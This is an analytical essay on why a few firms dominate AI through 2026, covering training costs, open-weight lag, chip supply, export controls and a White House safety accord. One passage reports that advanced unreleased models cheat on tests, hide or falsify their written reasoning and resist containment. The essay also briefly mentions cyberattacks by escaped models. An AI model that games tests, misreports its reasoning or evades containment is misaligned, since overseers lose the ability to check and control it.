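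The last feature was always the weakest, and Baruch admitted that the line was "not hard and fast". Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent of the isotope uranium-235. Many power reactors use 3 to 5 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. Enriching natural uranium to 4 percent takes most of the work needed to reach 90 percent, and the same centrifuges can do the rest. A country with a plant for reactor fuel is therefore much closer to a bomb than one might expect from these percentages.

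Centrifuge plants are smaller and easier to hide than the wartime plants Baruch had in mind, so even atomic weapons have become harder to control. A dangerous technology that people could copy as a computer file, such as the trained parameters of an AI model, would be harder still to control, though the chips that run it are physical goods.

The benefits lost to control matter too. Most people lose nothing from a ban on private plutonium sales, but they may lose a lot if the same rules block cheap electricity or a medical treatment. Secrecy makes that loss hard to measure, because outsiders cannot tell what they might have done with the information.

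## Why a few firms lead AI: training costs, chips and capital, 2012–2026

A few firms lead AI, mostly because the best models cost so much to train. No law reserves AI for them, whereas the Atomic Energy Act made the US government the country's only lawful producer of plutonium. Economists and lawyers disagree about whether the cost of training will keep rivals out for long. The answer also seems to differ between the models and the chips and data centres they run on.

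### The leaders in late 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make most frontier models. They sell access to the models but keep their parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) secret. Their closest competitors mostly make open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download and run.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares open-weight and closed models on an index designed for models released at different times. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with a score of 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. In October, the field looked even closer on a different index. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports scores of 58 for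 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 55 for Kimi, and 53 for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

Customers and money are less evenly spread than test scores. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reports 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Anthropic was earning more than $65 billion a year by August. Anthropic then raised about $81 billion by selling shares to the public in November (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, 2026).

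The biggest spenders are older technology companies. West (2026) told the US Senate's banking committee that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent $130.65 billion on data centres in the first quarter of 2026, 71 percent more than a year earlier. They expected to spend about $700 billion in the full year. Most of this pays for compute, the processing power used to train and run AI models. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, warned in December 2025 that three companies controlled two-thirds of AI compute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Brookings Panelists* (2025).

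### How the frontier left the universities

In 2012 a team at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a program that recognised objects in photographs far better than its competitors. Training took less than a week on two video-game graphics cards, which any university could afford.

Models kept improving as developers used more compute, and by 2020 researchers had found that the improvement was fairly predictable, which made large investments less risky. Korinek and Vipra report in *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) that the compute behind the leading models grew about fourfold a year over fifteen years. Spending grew more slowly, about 3.1-fold a year, because chips were getting cheaper. At that rate, if a leading model cost $1,000 to train in 2012, its 2022 successor would cost about $80 million.

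OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, which it released in 2023, and Google used an estimated $130 million of compute to train Gemini Ultra the same year. Such estimates usually leave out the trials before the final training run, so they understate the full cost.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for compute. By late 2024 Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into it. Researchers also moved to the companies that had the computers. The share of new AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022, though higher pay was probably part of the reason. Universities therefore lost the ability to build the best models, and they also lost people who could have trained the next generation of researchers.

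### Natural monopoly

A market is a natural monopoly when one firm can supply it at a lower total cost than two firms could, however they split the output. AI has high fixed costs and low running costs, a combination that can create a natural monopoly.

Suppose that training a model costs 1,000, that answering customers' questions costs 1 per unit, and that customers want 100 units.

| Arrangement | Training | Serving customers | Total |
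|---|---|---|---|
| One firm | 1,000 | 100 | 1,100 |
| Two firms, each training a model for 1,000 | 2,000 | 100 | 2,100 |
| A leader, and a follower that trains an equally good model for 100 | 1,100 | 100 | 1,200 |

If a second firm also has to spend 1,000 on training, the total cost nearly doubles. That firm will probably stay out of the market if it expects a price war, which leaves the leader with narrow control even though it has blocked no one.

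With a cheap follower, the market is still a natural monopoly, because serving it costs 1,200 with both firms and 1,100 with the leader alone. But the leader is in a much weaker position. If it serves everyone, it has to charge 11 a unit to cover its costs, while the follower could cover its own by charging 2. The leader therefore has to earn back its training cost before the follower arrives. If it sells 50 units in a six-month lead, it needs to charge 21 a unit, which customers will pay only if the new model does something valuable that older ones can't.

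A second firm raises the total cost by a smaller percentage in a larger market. If customers wanted 10,000 units, one firm could supply them for 11,000 in total, while two firms that each spent 1,000 training a model would spend 12,000 between them. The second firm would add only 9 percent to the total, compared with 91 percent in the small market.

### What a newcomer needs besides money

Korinek and Vipra expect access to compute to remain the main bottleneck, but a newcomer needs other things too, including data. High-quality, publicly available text is running out, which favours companies with their own supply, such as Google with YouTube or xAI with posts on X. Websites have also begun to block the programs that collect training data. By one count, 79 percent of American news sites blocked OpenAI's. Developers can partly replace such data with model-generated text, but that takes still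 more compute.

Skilled people are also scarce, and they prefer employers with plenty of compute and other good researchers. A newcomer usually has to pay extra to hire them away from the leading firms.

Some companies also own several stages of the business. Google designs AI chips, trains models on them and puts the models into Gmail. This can lower prices, because separate firms would each add a profit margin, but it can also leave a firm dependent on a competitor. In 2024 Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of cloud computing (computers that customers rent over the internet) while developing its own models. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI.

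They also describe a feedback loop that earlier monopolists did not have. A company with better models can use them to build the next ones faster, so a small lead might keep growing. In 2024, AI produced over a quarter of Google's new code. By September 2026, Claude was writing over 90 percent of Anthropic's code contributions, as Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026). The loop has clearly become stronger, but competitors have coding models too, so the leader's advantage depends on how much better its models are.

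But Korinek and Vipra's own evidence shows growing competition. Their first draft, in September 2023, described GPT-4 as well ahead of every other model. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had produced models better than the original GPT-4. In blind comparisons of the two top-ranked models, users could be expected to prefer the leader's answers only about 55 percent of the time. OpenAI had cut the cost of a given amount of output by 92 percent in less than twenty months, and many observers thought that prices barely covered the cost of running the models.

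Elon Musk's company xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. This shows that a newcomer did not need anyone's permission, as it would have under narrow control. It is weaker evidence that newcomers without a billionaire backer could do the same, and Korinek and Vipra describe the market as open to those willing to spend enough.

### Early rules or waiting

In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Narechania and Sitaraman (2024) argue that governments should not wait to see which tendency prevails. They think the industry's basic structure is already stable enough to regulate, although models change quickly. Narechania had argued in 2022 that machine learning has features of a natural monopoly. Training is expensive and each further answer is cheap, and a popular product collects data that improves it and attracts more users.

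They want rules that apply in advance, because antitrust lawsuits deal with one company at a time after the damage. The Bell case supports them, since the government sued in 1974 and the break-up came only in 1984. Baer and Wheeler, in *Too little, too late*, make the same complaint about technology markets in general. Narechania and Sitaraman's options include:

- requiring companies to serve all customers on equal terms
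- separating businesses at different stages of the industry
- making it easier to combine products from different companies
- building public alternatives.

They also warn that delay gives AI companies time to gain enough political influence to prevent regulation or weaken it.

In reply, *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the market for models is competitive and likely to stay so. It first compares training costs with the size of the market. Training GPT-5 may have cost about $1 billion, and running OpenAI's models perhaps another $5 billion a year, while the company expected revenue of over $13 billion in 2025. On these figures, the market for models is more like the 10,000-unit market than the 100-unit one.

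The comparison is too favourable, however, because a company that has to replace its model every few months pays for training each time, as well as for research and failed attempts. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that the leading companies were losing money, and attribute the losses to heavy investment in research and growth. That may be right, but a newcomer has to make the same kind of investment.

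Their argument about followers is better. They cite an estimate that the cost of training a model of a given quality halves every eight months. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $12.5 million in two years. Each further improvement also takes much more compute than the last, so a company with a tenth of the leader's compute may not be far behind. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model much better than GPT-4 for a little over $5 million, though this excludes the cost of the research behind it. DeepSeek published its methods and the finished model, so others did not have to rediscover them, whereas American chemical firms had to rediscover much of what BASF's patents left out.

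Goldstein and Salib also dispute that popular products improve faster. Until late 2024, developers improved models mainly by training them on more human writing. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, perhaps hundreds, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Progress then depends on good problems and ways to check the answers, which engineers can create without many users. Too much training on users' reactions can even make a model worse, as OpenAI found in 2025 when a version of GPT-4o became excessively flattering. Goldstein and Salib accept that user data could matter again for work that is hard to simulate, such as an electrician's.

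They favor doing nothing for now, even if AI turns out to be a natural monopoly. They fear that a regulator would have to choose a direction for the technology when even experts can't tell which approach will work. They also think a few months of high profits may be about the right reward for building a better model, although research on competition and innovation is not precise enough to support that.

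AI companies would still be important even if competition kept their profits low. In one of Goldstein and Salib's scenarios, four AI companies each take in $10 trillion in 2045, together about 6 percent of the world economy, but keep only 1 percent of that revenue as profit.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

If followers catch up quickly, a few firms control any given level of capability only briefly. Raschka measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached an open-weight model's score. When Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's parameters on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out. Ergo was 177 days behind.

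The gap has varied without closing or steadily widening. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in 2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that uses a different general index, once estimated an average lag of three months and later estimated four months for the period since January 2026.

More specialised tests tend to show longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months for hacking and about seven for working out how to assemble IKEA furniture from photographs. The UK's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for hacking, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). An analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions,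 but eight to ten on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen.

If progress sped up, a steady lag in months would leave a bigger gap between what the leaders' models and other models can do. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months in the length of tasks they can complete, measured by how long a person would need. Assuming that this length doubles every five and a half months, closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long, so if the best closed model can manage a 12-hour job, the best open one can manage about 7 hours. If the length doubled every two months, the same lag would mean that closed models could handle tasks more than four times as long.

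Overall, the evidence fits Goldstein and Salib's account better. They wrote that open-weight models were about six months behind, and the best one is now closer than that on general tests. Followers also put some pressure on prices. Kimi costs the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. Cloutier and colleagues report that open-weight models can now do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic rich, and that investors fear AI models will become a cheap commodity. But Anthropic can still charge twice as much for a slightly better model, because some customers need the best one available, and others may not trust a Chinese model or may not want to switch.

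Narechania and Sitaraman's doubts about open-weight models are still partly justified. Mozilla found that none of sixteen notable releases came with a full account of its training data, so outsiders can run and modify these models but cannot easily rebuild them. Outsiders depend on the original developers to keep releasing new models, and a company that gives models away because it is behind may stop once it catches up. Korinek and Vipra explain that Meta gave Llama away partly because it had started late and earned its money from advertising, so it had little to lose.

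The public lag may also understate the leaders' advantage. Raschka notes that they may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. This matters most for the feedback loop that Korinek and Vipra describe, because a company can use a private model for its own research.

### Chips and cloud computing

A business that downloads Kimi for free still needs chips to run it, and the supply of chips is much more concentrated. Estimates from 2023 and early 2024 give Nvidia between 80 and 98 percent of the market for AI chips. Nvidia designs its chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. When Narechania and Sitaraman wrote, Samsung was the only other company that could make similar ones. Both manufacturers need machines that cost up to $200 million each from ASML, a Dutch company that then had no competitors.

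Goldstein and Salib agree that chips and cloud computing look substantially more concentrated than models. They are unsure how long this will last, because AMD, Intel and Google are trying to take business from Nvidia. New competitors enter the chip market more slowly than the model market, though, because chip factories, unlike models, can't be downloaded.

Nvidia's position seems more likely to make AI expensive than to give one developer control of it. Nvidia has supplied all the leading developers and earns more by selling to many of them. But when chips are scarce, it has to choose which customers to supply first, and in 2024 the US Department of Justice was reportedly concerned about how it did so. Governments can also restrict chip exports more easily because there are so few suppliers.

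Cloud computing is a more direct threat to competition. Narechania and Sitaraman report that Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate it, and all three also make AI models or products that compete with their customers'. Bell was in a similar position when it owned the telephone network and sold telephones. Kshirsagar, in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, adds that these companies can see from usage data which of their customers' products are succeeding and copy them. Railway companies, by contrast, could see how much grain a farmer shipped but not how profitable the farm was.

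These companies have smaller competitors in the cloud market. One of them, Fireworks, was processing over 40 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day in August 2026, according to Cloutier and colleagues. That was about twice as many as outside developers were sending through OpenAI's interface at the end of March. But these competitors still need to buy or rent chips.

### What a bust might do

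A financial crash could make the AI industry more concentrated, even if nobody planned it. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that unless regulators act first, dominant companies could absorb weakened rivals, as happened with railroads.

American railroad construction went through three booms and busts between 1869 and 1896. Spending peaked at $400 million a year in the early 1870s, nearly 5 percent of GDP, according to Fortune (2026). By comparison, the $700 billion that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 is roughly 2 percent of American GDP. After the panic of 1873, financiers bought and merged bankrupt lines, and by the early 1900s seven groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track.

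Kshirsagar points out that the public still gained from the railroads, because the track lasted for decades and farmers kept much of what they earned by reaching bigger markets. But AI chips may be worth little after one to three years, so a crash would not leave newcomers with cheap equipment to build on. Only companies with plenty of cash could keep buying new chips, and Kshirsagar names the same four.

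Chips may not lose their value so quickly. The large cloud companies have generally assumed in their accounts that servers last about five or six years. A crash might also hurt the companies that Wheeler and Kshirsagar expect to benefit. West cites a Morgan Stanley projection that the big technology companies will spend nearly $3 trillion through 2028 but generate only half of that in cash, so they would have to borrow or raise the rest. A downloaded model keeps working after its developer goes bankrupt, though it would soon be out of date if nobody paid to train its successor.

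Larger companies have already taken over weaker rivals, even without a crash. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon and Google made similar deals with Adept and Character.ai. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of training was an important reason for these deals. They make Wheeler's warning more plausible, since a crash would leave more start-ups unable to pay for their next model.

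### Does concentration slow discovery?

So far the harm from concentration has concerned prices and competition. Frey (2025), in *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise*, fears that it will also lead to fewer discoveries. In Frey's view, central control works well for improving known methods, but breakthroughs need many people trying different things. The Soviet Union's planned electronics centre at Zelenograd never matched Silicon Valley. Japanese car workers were 17 percent more productive than American ones by 1980, but about two-thirds of Japanese industrial research went into better processes, and the country fell behind when software became more important. The United States meanwhile used antitrust law to open markets that IBM and AT&T had dominated.

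These comparisons are suggestive, but the countries differed in many other ways. Some of Frey's evidence about AI is also out of date. Frey wrote that language models had grown 10,000-fold between 2019 and 2024 and still scored only about 5 percent on ARC, a test of reasoning. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the test, according to ARC Prize (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Frey was partly right that larger models would not be enough, since reinforcement learning contributed much of the progress. But the large companies that Frey expected to slow discovery did much of that work.

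The history of language models supports Frey better. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's models, in 2017. Google had more money and computers than almost anyone, but OpenAI, then a small laboratory, was the first to bet heavily on large language models. The models' success surprised Google. If Google had controlled who could use the transformer, the public might have waited longer for these models.

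Smaller projects also explore uses that the leading companies have little reason to pursue. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in New Zealand that builds speech models for the Māori language, and an AI model that diagnoses disease in cassava plants and runs on East African farmers' phones without a signal. Neither project needs a frontier model, so the cost of training one does not prevent this work.

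## Steps by AI firms and governments to hold back rivals, 2019–2026

The cost of training keeps most newcomers away from the frontier, but AI companies and governments have also deliberately shut some people out. OpenAI stopped publishing its best models, several companies forbid their customers to build competing ones, and the United States has cut Chinese developers off from the best chips. Such steps can count as blocking even when there is a good reason for them. The companies and governments mostly cite safety or national security, though some have openly cited competition too.

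### From published models to paid access

Until 2019, AI laboratories usually published their language models. Google let anyone download BERT, its leading model of 2018. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version. The company said in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019) that it feared misuse, such as fake news and spam. That August, two recent graduates of Brown University released their own replica, made with about $50,000 of computing time. OpenAI published the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

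From June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as an online service. The announcement, *OpenAI API* (2020), explained that sales would pay for research, that few outsiders could afford to run so large a model, and that the company could cut off anyone who misused it. Three months later Microsoft bought an exclusive licence to the underlying model. Other companies could pay to use GPT-3 but could not run it themselves. Meta gave researchers a model of the same size in May 2022, nearly two years after OpenAI launched its service.

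OpenAI later became franker about competition. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) left out the model's size, hardware and training method because of "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". This secrecy did not hold rivals back for long. By November 2024, 16 laboratories had built models that surpassed the original GPT-4. In August 2025 OpenAI again released open-weight models, though not its best ones.

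Keeping a model private is a mild form of exclusion because it doesn't stop others from building their own. A company that gave every model away might never earn back the cost of training.

### Terms against competing models

Contracts go further, because they restrict what customers may do with something they have paid for. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers to "use Output to develop models that compete with OpenAI", and Anthropic and Google have similar terms. Suppose a law firm pays for 50,000 contract summaries, uses them to train a small model, and sells that model to other law firms. It may well be breaking the terms, although a model that summarises contracts endangers nobody. Such a rule is hard to explain by safety and looks more like ordinary protection against customers who would use a product to undercut its maker.

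Meta gave its Llama models away but still restricted how rivals could use them. The 2023 licence for Llama 2 banned using the model's output to improve other language models, and companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use the model. Meta dropped the ban in 2024 but kept the permission requirement for large companies.

Anthropic has refused to supply competitors at least twice. In June 2025 it cut most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a start-up with a popular coding tool, after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan told TechCrunch that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. The purchase fell through, another company bought Windsurf, and Anthropic restored the supply. In August Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude. According to Wired, OpenAI's engineers had used Claude's coding tools in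 ways that broke Anthropic's terms. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models was standard in the industry.

These are clear acts against named rivals, but they did little to slow OpenAI, which launched GPT-5 within days of losing access. Windsurf had more to lose, because many of its customers wanted Claude and it had less than a week's notice. Such terms probably have the most effect on small companies that depend on a supplier. The effect is hard to measure, because start-ups seldom announce that they dropped a plan for fear of being cut off.

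### Limits on distillation

In distillation, a developer sends a strong AI model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. In *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer ran to 1,000 tokens and cost $15 per million tokens, the answers would have cost about $240,000. A frontier model costs hundreds of times as much to train, which gives its developer a reason to object.

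Anthropic's main argument is that distilled copies of Claude are a security risk, because they may lack the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. It also cited competition in September 2025, when it stopped selling to companies under majority Chinese ownership and warned that they could use distillation to compete with firms in the United States and allied countries.

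OpenAI has hidden the full step-by-step reasoning of its models since September 2024. That reasoning would be especially useful to anyone training another model to imitate them, and *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024) lists "competitive advantage" among the company's motives for hiding it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model about four months later, so hiding the steps did not delay it by much.

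Later safeguards seem to work better. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI missed its November release date for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. An unnamed source blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. That month, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, a smaller model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If that is true, losing access to American models may push some developers to find better methods.

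### Models for selected users, or for nobody outside

Some companies also limit who may use their strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about fifty organisations, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic wanted defenders to fix the flaws before attackers had similar tools. The organisations included Google and Microsoft, which suggests that keeping rivals out was not the main aim. But large companies were much more likely to be invited than small ones. Open-weight models trail the strongest models by six or seven months in hacking, so the restriction could probably give defenders only about that much time.

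By November 2026 some people at Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to go further. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites more than two dozen sources who describe unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones and very hard to contain in tests. Many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. One reason is that training rewards models for passing tests, and more capable models are better at passing them by cheating. Another is that researchers used to catch bad behaviour by reading a model's written reasoning, but the most advanced models have sometimes hidden that reasoning or written a misleading version.

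These are serious grounds for restriction. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, it can't take them back, and a single user could do great damage with a model that is good enough at hacking or designing pathogens. The argument is much like the one for keeping plutonium in a few hands, and it doesn't depend on the companies' motives, since a restriction can be worth having even if they profit from it.

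However, keeping a model internal deals with only some of the danger. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) point out in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* that the cyberattacks of summer 2026, on the model-sharing website Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States, came from unreleased models that companies were still developing and testing. Anthropic similarly told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and said it might slow down or hold back.

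Internal use concentrates power further. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix et al., 2025) warns that a company could use unreleased models to speed up its own research and gain a great deal of power before anyone outside noticed. A company that used such a model to design better chips or trade shares would not need to publish anything.

Mills describes a compromise that some people favour, in which the companies keep the models and sell products for business, science and other fields. A pharmaceutical company could buy help with a drug but could not use the model to build a rival AI system. Outsiders would get some of the benefits, chosen by the model's owner. This would be narrow control in the fullest sense, and it may be the right choice if the models are as dangerous as these employees think. But outsiders would then need a way to check the companies' claims about the danger, because only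 the companies could judge it and they would profit from exaggerating it.

### Exclusive deals and lobbying

Microsoft became OpenAI's only cloud supplier when it invested in the start-up in 2019. This shut out other cloud companies, but it also held OpenAI back, since Microsoft could not build data centres fast enough. Microsoft loosened the arrangement in January 2025 and gave up its right of first refusal that October. Within a week, OpenAI signed a $38 billion deal with Amazon.

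More recent deals have mostly reserved supplies for one buyer. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix targeting 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month, which Tom's Hardware put at up to 40 percent of world output. An order that size can raise prices for every other developer even if the buyer simply needs the chips. Calling it blocking would require some evidence that the buyer intended to hold back rivals or left chips unused.

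The companies have also lobbied over who should be allowed to build AI. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the US Senate to create an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability. Microsoft supported licensing, while IBM opposed a new agency. Altman wanted to spare start-ups and open-source projects, but Andrew Ng, a co-founder of one of Google's AI research groups, accused large companies of exaggerating AI's dangers so that regulation would burden open-source rivals.

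Congress never created the licence, so it excluded nobody. In May 2025 Altman told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. This reversal counts somewhat against Ng's theory. OpenAI had far more competitors in 2025 than in 2023, so if it had wanted licences mainly to keep rivals out, it should have wanted them more by then. But Washington had also become much less friendly to regulation, and Altman may simply have adapted to that.

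Anthropic has urged tighter controls on chip sales to China, which would slow the rivals closest behind it. Nvidia, which would lose customers, has argued against the controls. Both companies appeal to the national interest.

### US chip controls

The American government has been more open than most companies about wanting to hold a rival back. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Three weeks later the government imposed its first broad controls on AI chips. Their official purpose was to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons and intelligence work, but they also applied to ordinary Chinese companies.

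| Date | American step | Position of Chinese buyers afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the best AI chips | Could still buy versions with slower links between chips |
| October 2023 | Licences for those versions too | Could buy the weaker H20 |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system | Little change, as the government never enforced it |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Could buy it again from that summer, after Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 percent of the revenue |
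| December 2025 | Permission to sell the stronger H200, for 25 percent of the revenue | Could buy a better chip than before, if both governments approved |
| November 2026 | Licences for remote use of chips abroad | Lose large-scale access through foreign data centres unless the US grants a licence |

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a clear long-term trend towards tighter controls, despite the reversals. The fees are hard to reconcile with the official reasoning, because taking a quarter of the price does not make a chip any safer in Chinese hands.

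Chinese companies got around the rules partly by renting chips in other countries. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix was running Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia. The rule of 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), it aligns the controls on remote access with those on chip shipments. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's official term for AI.) Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, Jensen Huang.

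The rule's full text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), sets out whom it affects:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre needs a licence if they know that it will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China or another country under a US arms embargo.
- Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence.
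- Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need a licence because of the risk that buyers will pass the chips on. American companies operating there are exempt if the seller reports the sale.
- Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt.

Morrison Foerster gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800 (1,979 × 8), and roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 chips with about the same score each, or 2.7 times the threshold. The rule counts linked data centres together, but a company could perhaps stay under the threshold by renting 700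 chips at each of several unconnected sites. That might be enough to run models for customers, but it would be a bad way to train a large one.

Moonshot, which makes the best open-weight model, expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times. Suppose each of its models comes out two months behind the American leaders, who improve steadily. With a release every six months, Moonshot's lag grows from two months to eight before the next model arrives, and averages five. With a release every twelve months, the lag grows to fourteen months and averages eight. The slower schedule alone would put Moonshot three months further behind on average. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a possible gap of up to nine months.

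These are forecasts, and the worst case may not happen, because the government will consider licence applications one by one. Moonshot may also gain from stressing the harm if that helps it win a licence or support at home. But The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* notes that the American government and American AI companies are now attacking the methods of Chinese developers at the same time. Restrictions on chips and distillation are harder to escape together than separately, because a developer short of chips could previously save compute by distilling, and one that could not distil could use more compute.

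Developers outside China may benefit. The Business Times reports that Asian data centres are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, and that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 in late November. This 7 percent fall could have many other causes, but some fall is likely when a government removes a group of large buyers.

### China's draft controls

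China proposed its own export controls on 16 October 2026. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft lists 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. It would restrict companies from installing the listed models abroad but let foreigners keep using them through websites and apps. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. The commerce ministry said that its aims included preventing misuse and that most AI technology could still be exported freely.

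The draft controls would mainly exclude foreign companies that want to run an unpublished Chinese model on their own computers. There are probably few such companies today, since the Chinese models that foreigners use most are open-weight. The controls could matter much more if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models. Foreign users would then have to send their data to a Chinese company's service, and Beijing could cut them off.

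China has also kept American chips out. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying one of Nvidia's chips, apparently to help Chinese manufacturers. Chinese AI developers are therefore short of chips partly because of their own government.

### Could the White House Accord burden smaller rivals?

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

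1. Controls that watch what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including whether it hacks into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work.
3. An outside auditor that checks them too.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems.

The companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies that met officials in December were the same six, with SpaceX in place of xAI, which it owns.

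For now the accord places no burden on anyone who did not sign it. It creates no legal duties, and Trump called it only morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises its terms as "police yourselves". Starting with large laboratories also made sense because the attacks by escaped models had come from them.

The measures could hurt smaller companies if they become required. The text raises the possibility of turning them into law, and the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Even without a law, large customers or insurers might start to demand the same audits from everyone. If the audits, the internal team and the board committee cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.03 percent of revenue for a company earning $65 billion, and 20 percent for one earning $100 million. Quality standards caused similar trouble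 for the makers of cheap stockings in the seventeenth century.

A law could avoid most of this by exempting small developers. California's AI safety law of 2025, for example, places its heaviest duties on companies with revenue above $500 million. Open-weight models are a harder problem. A developer cannot monitor a model that other people have downloaded, so a law that required monitoring during deployment could rule out open-weight models from developers of any size. Meta is the only signatory that built its AI business on giving models away, and it too has reasons to protect its newer products.

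### Did exclusion cause the concentration?

The dates suggest that exclusion was not the original cause of AI's concentration. Universities lost the ability to train the best models during the 2010s, when laboratories still published most of their work, including Google's 2017 paper on the transformer. OpenAI restricted access to GPT-3 in 2020 and became secretive about its methods in 2023, yet many other laboratories soon overtook GPT-4. Far fewer would probably have done so if secrecy and contract terms had been strong barriers.

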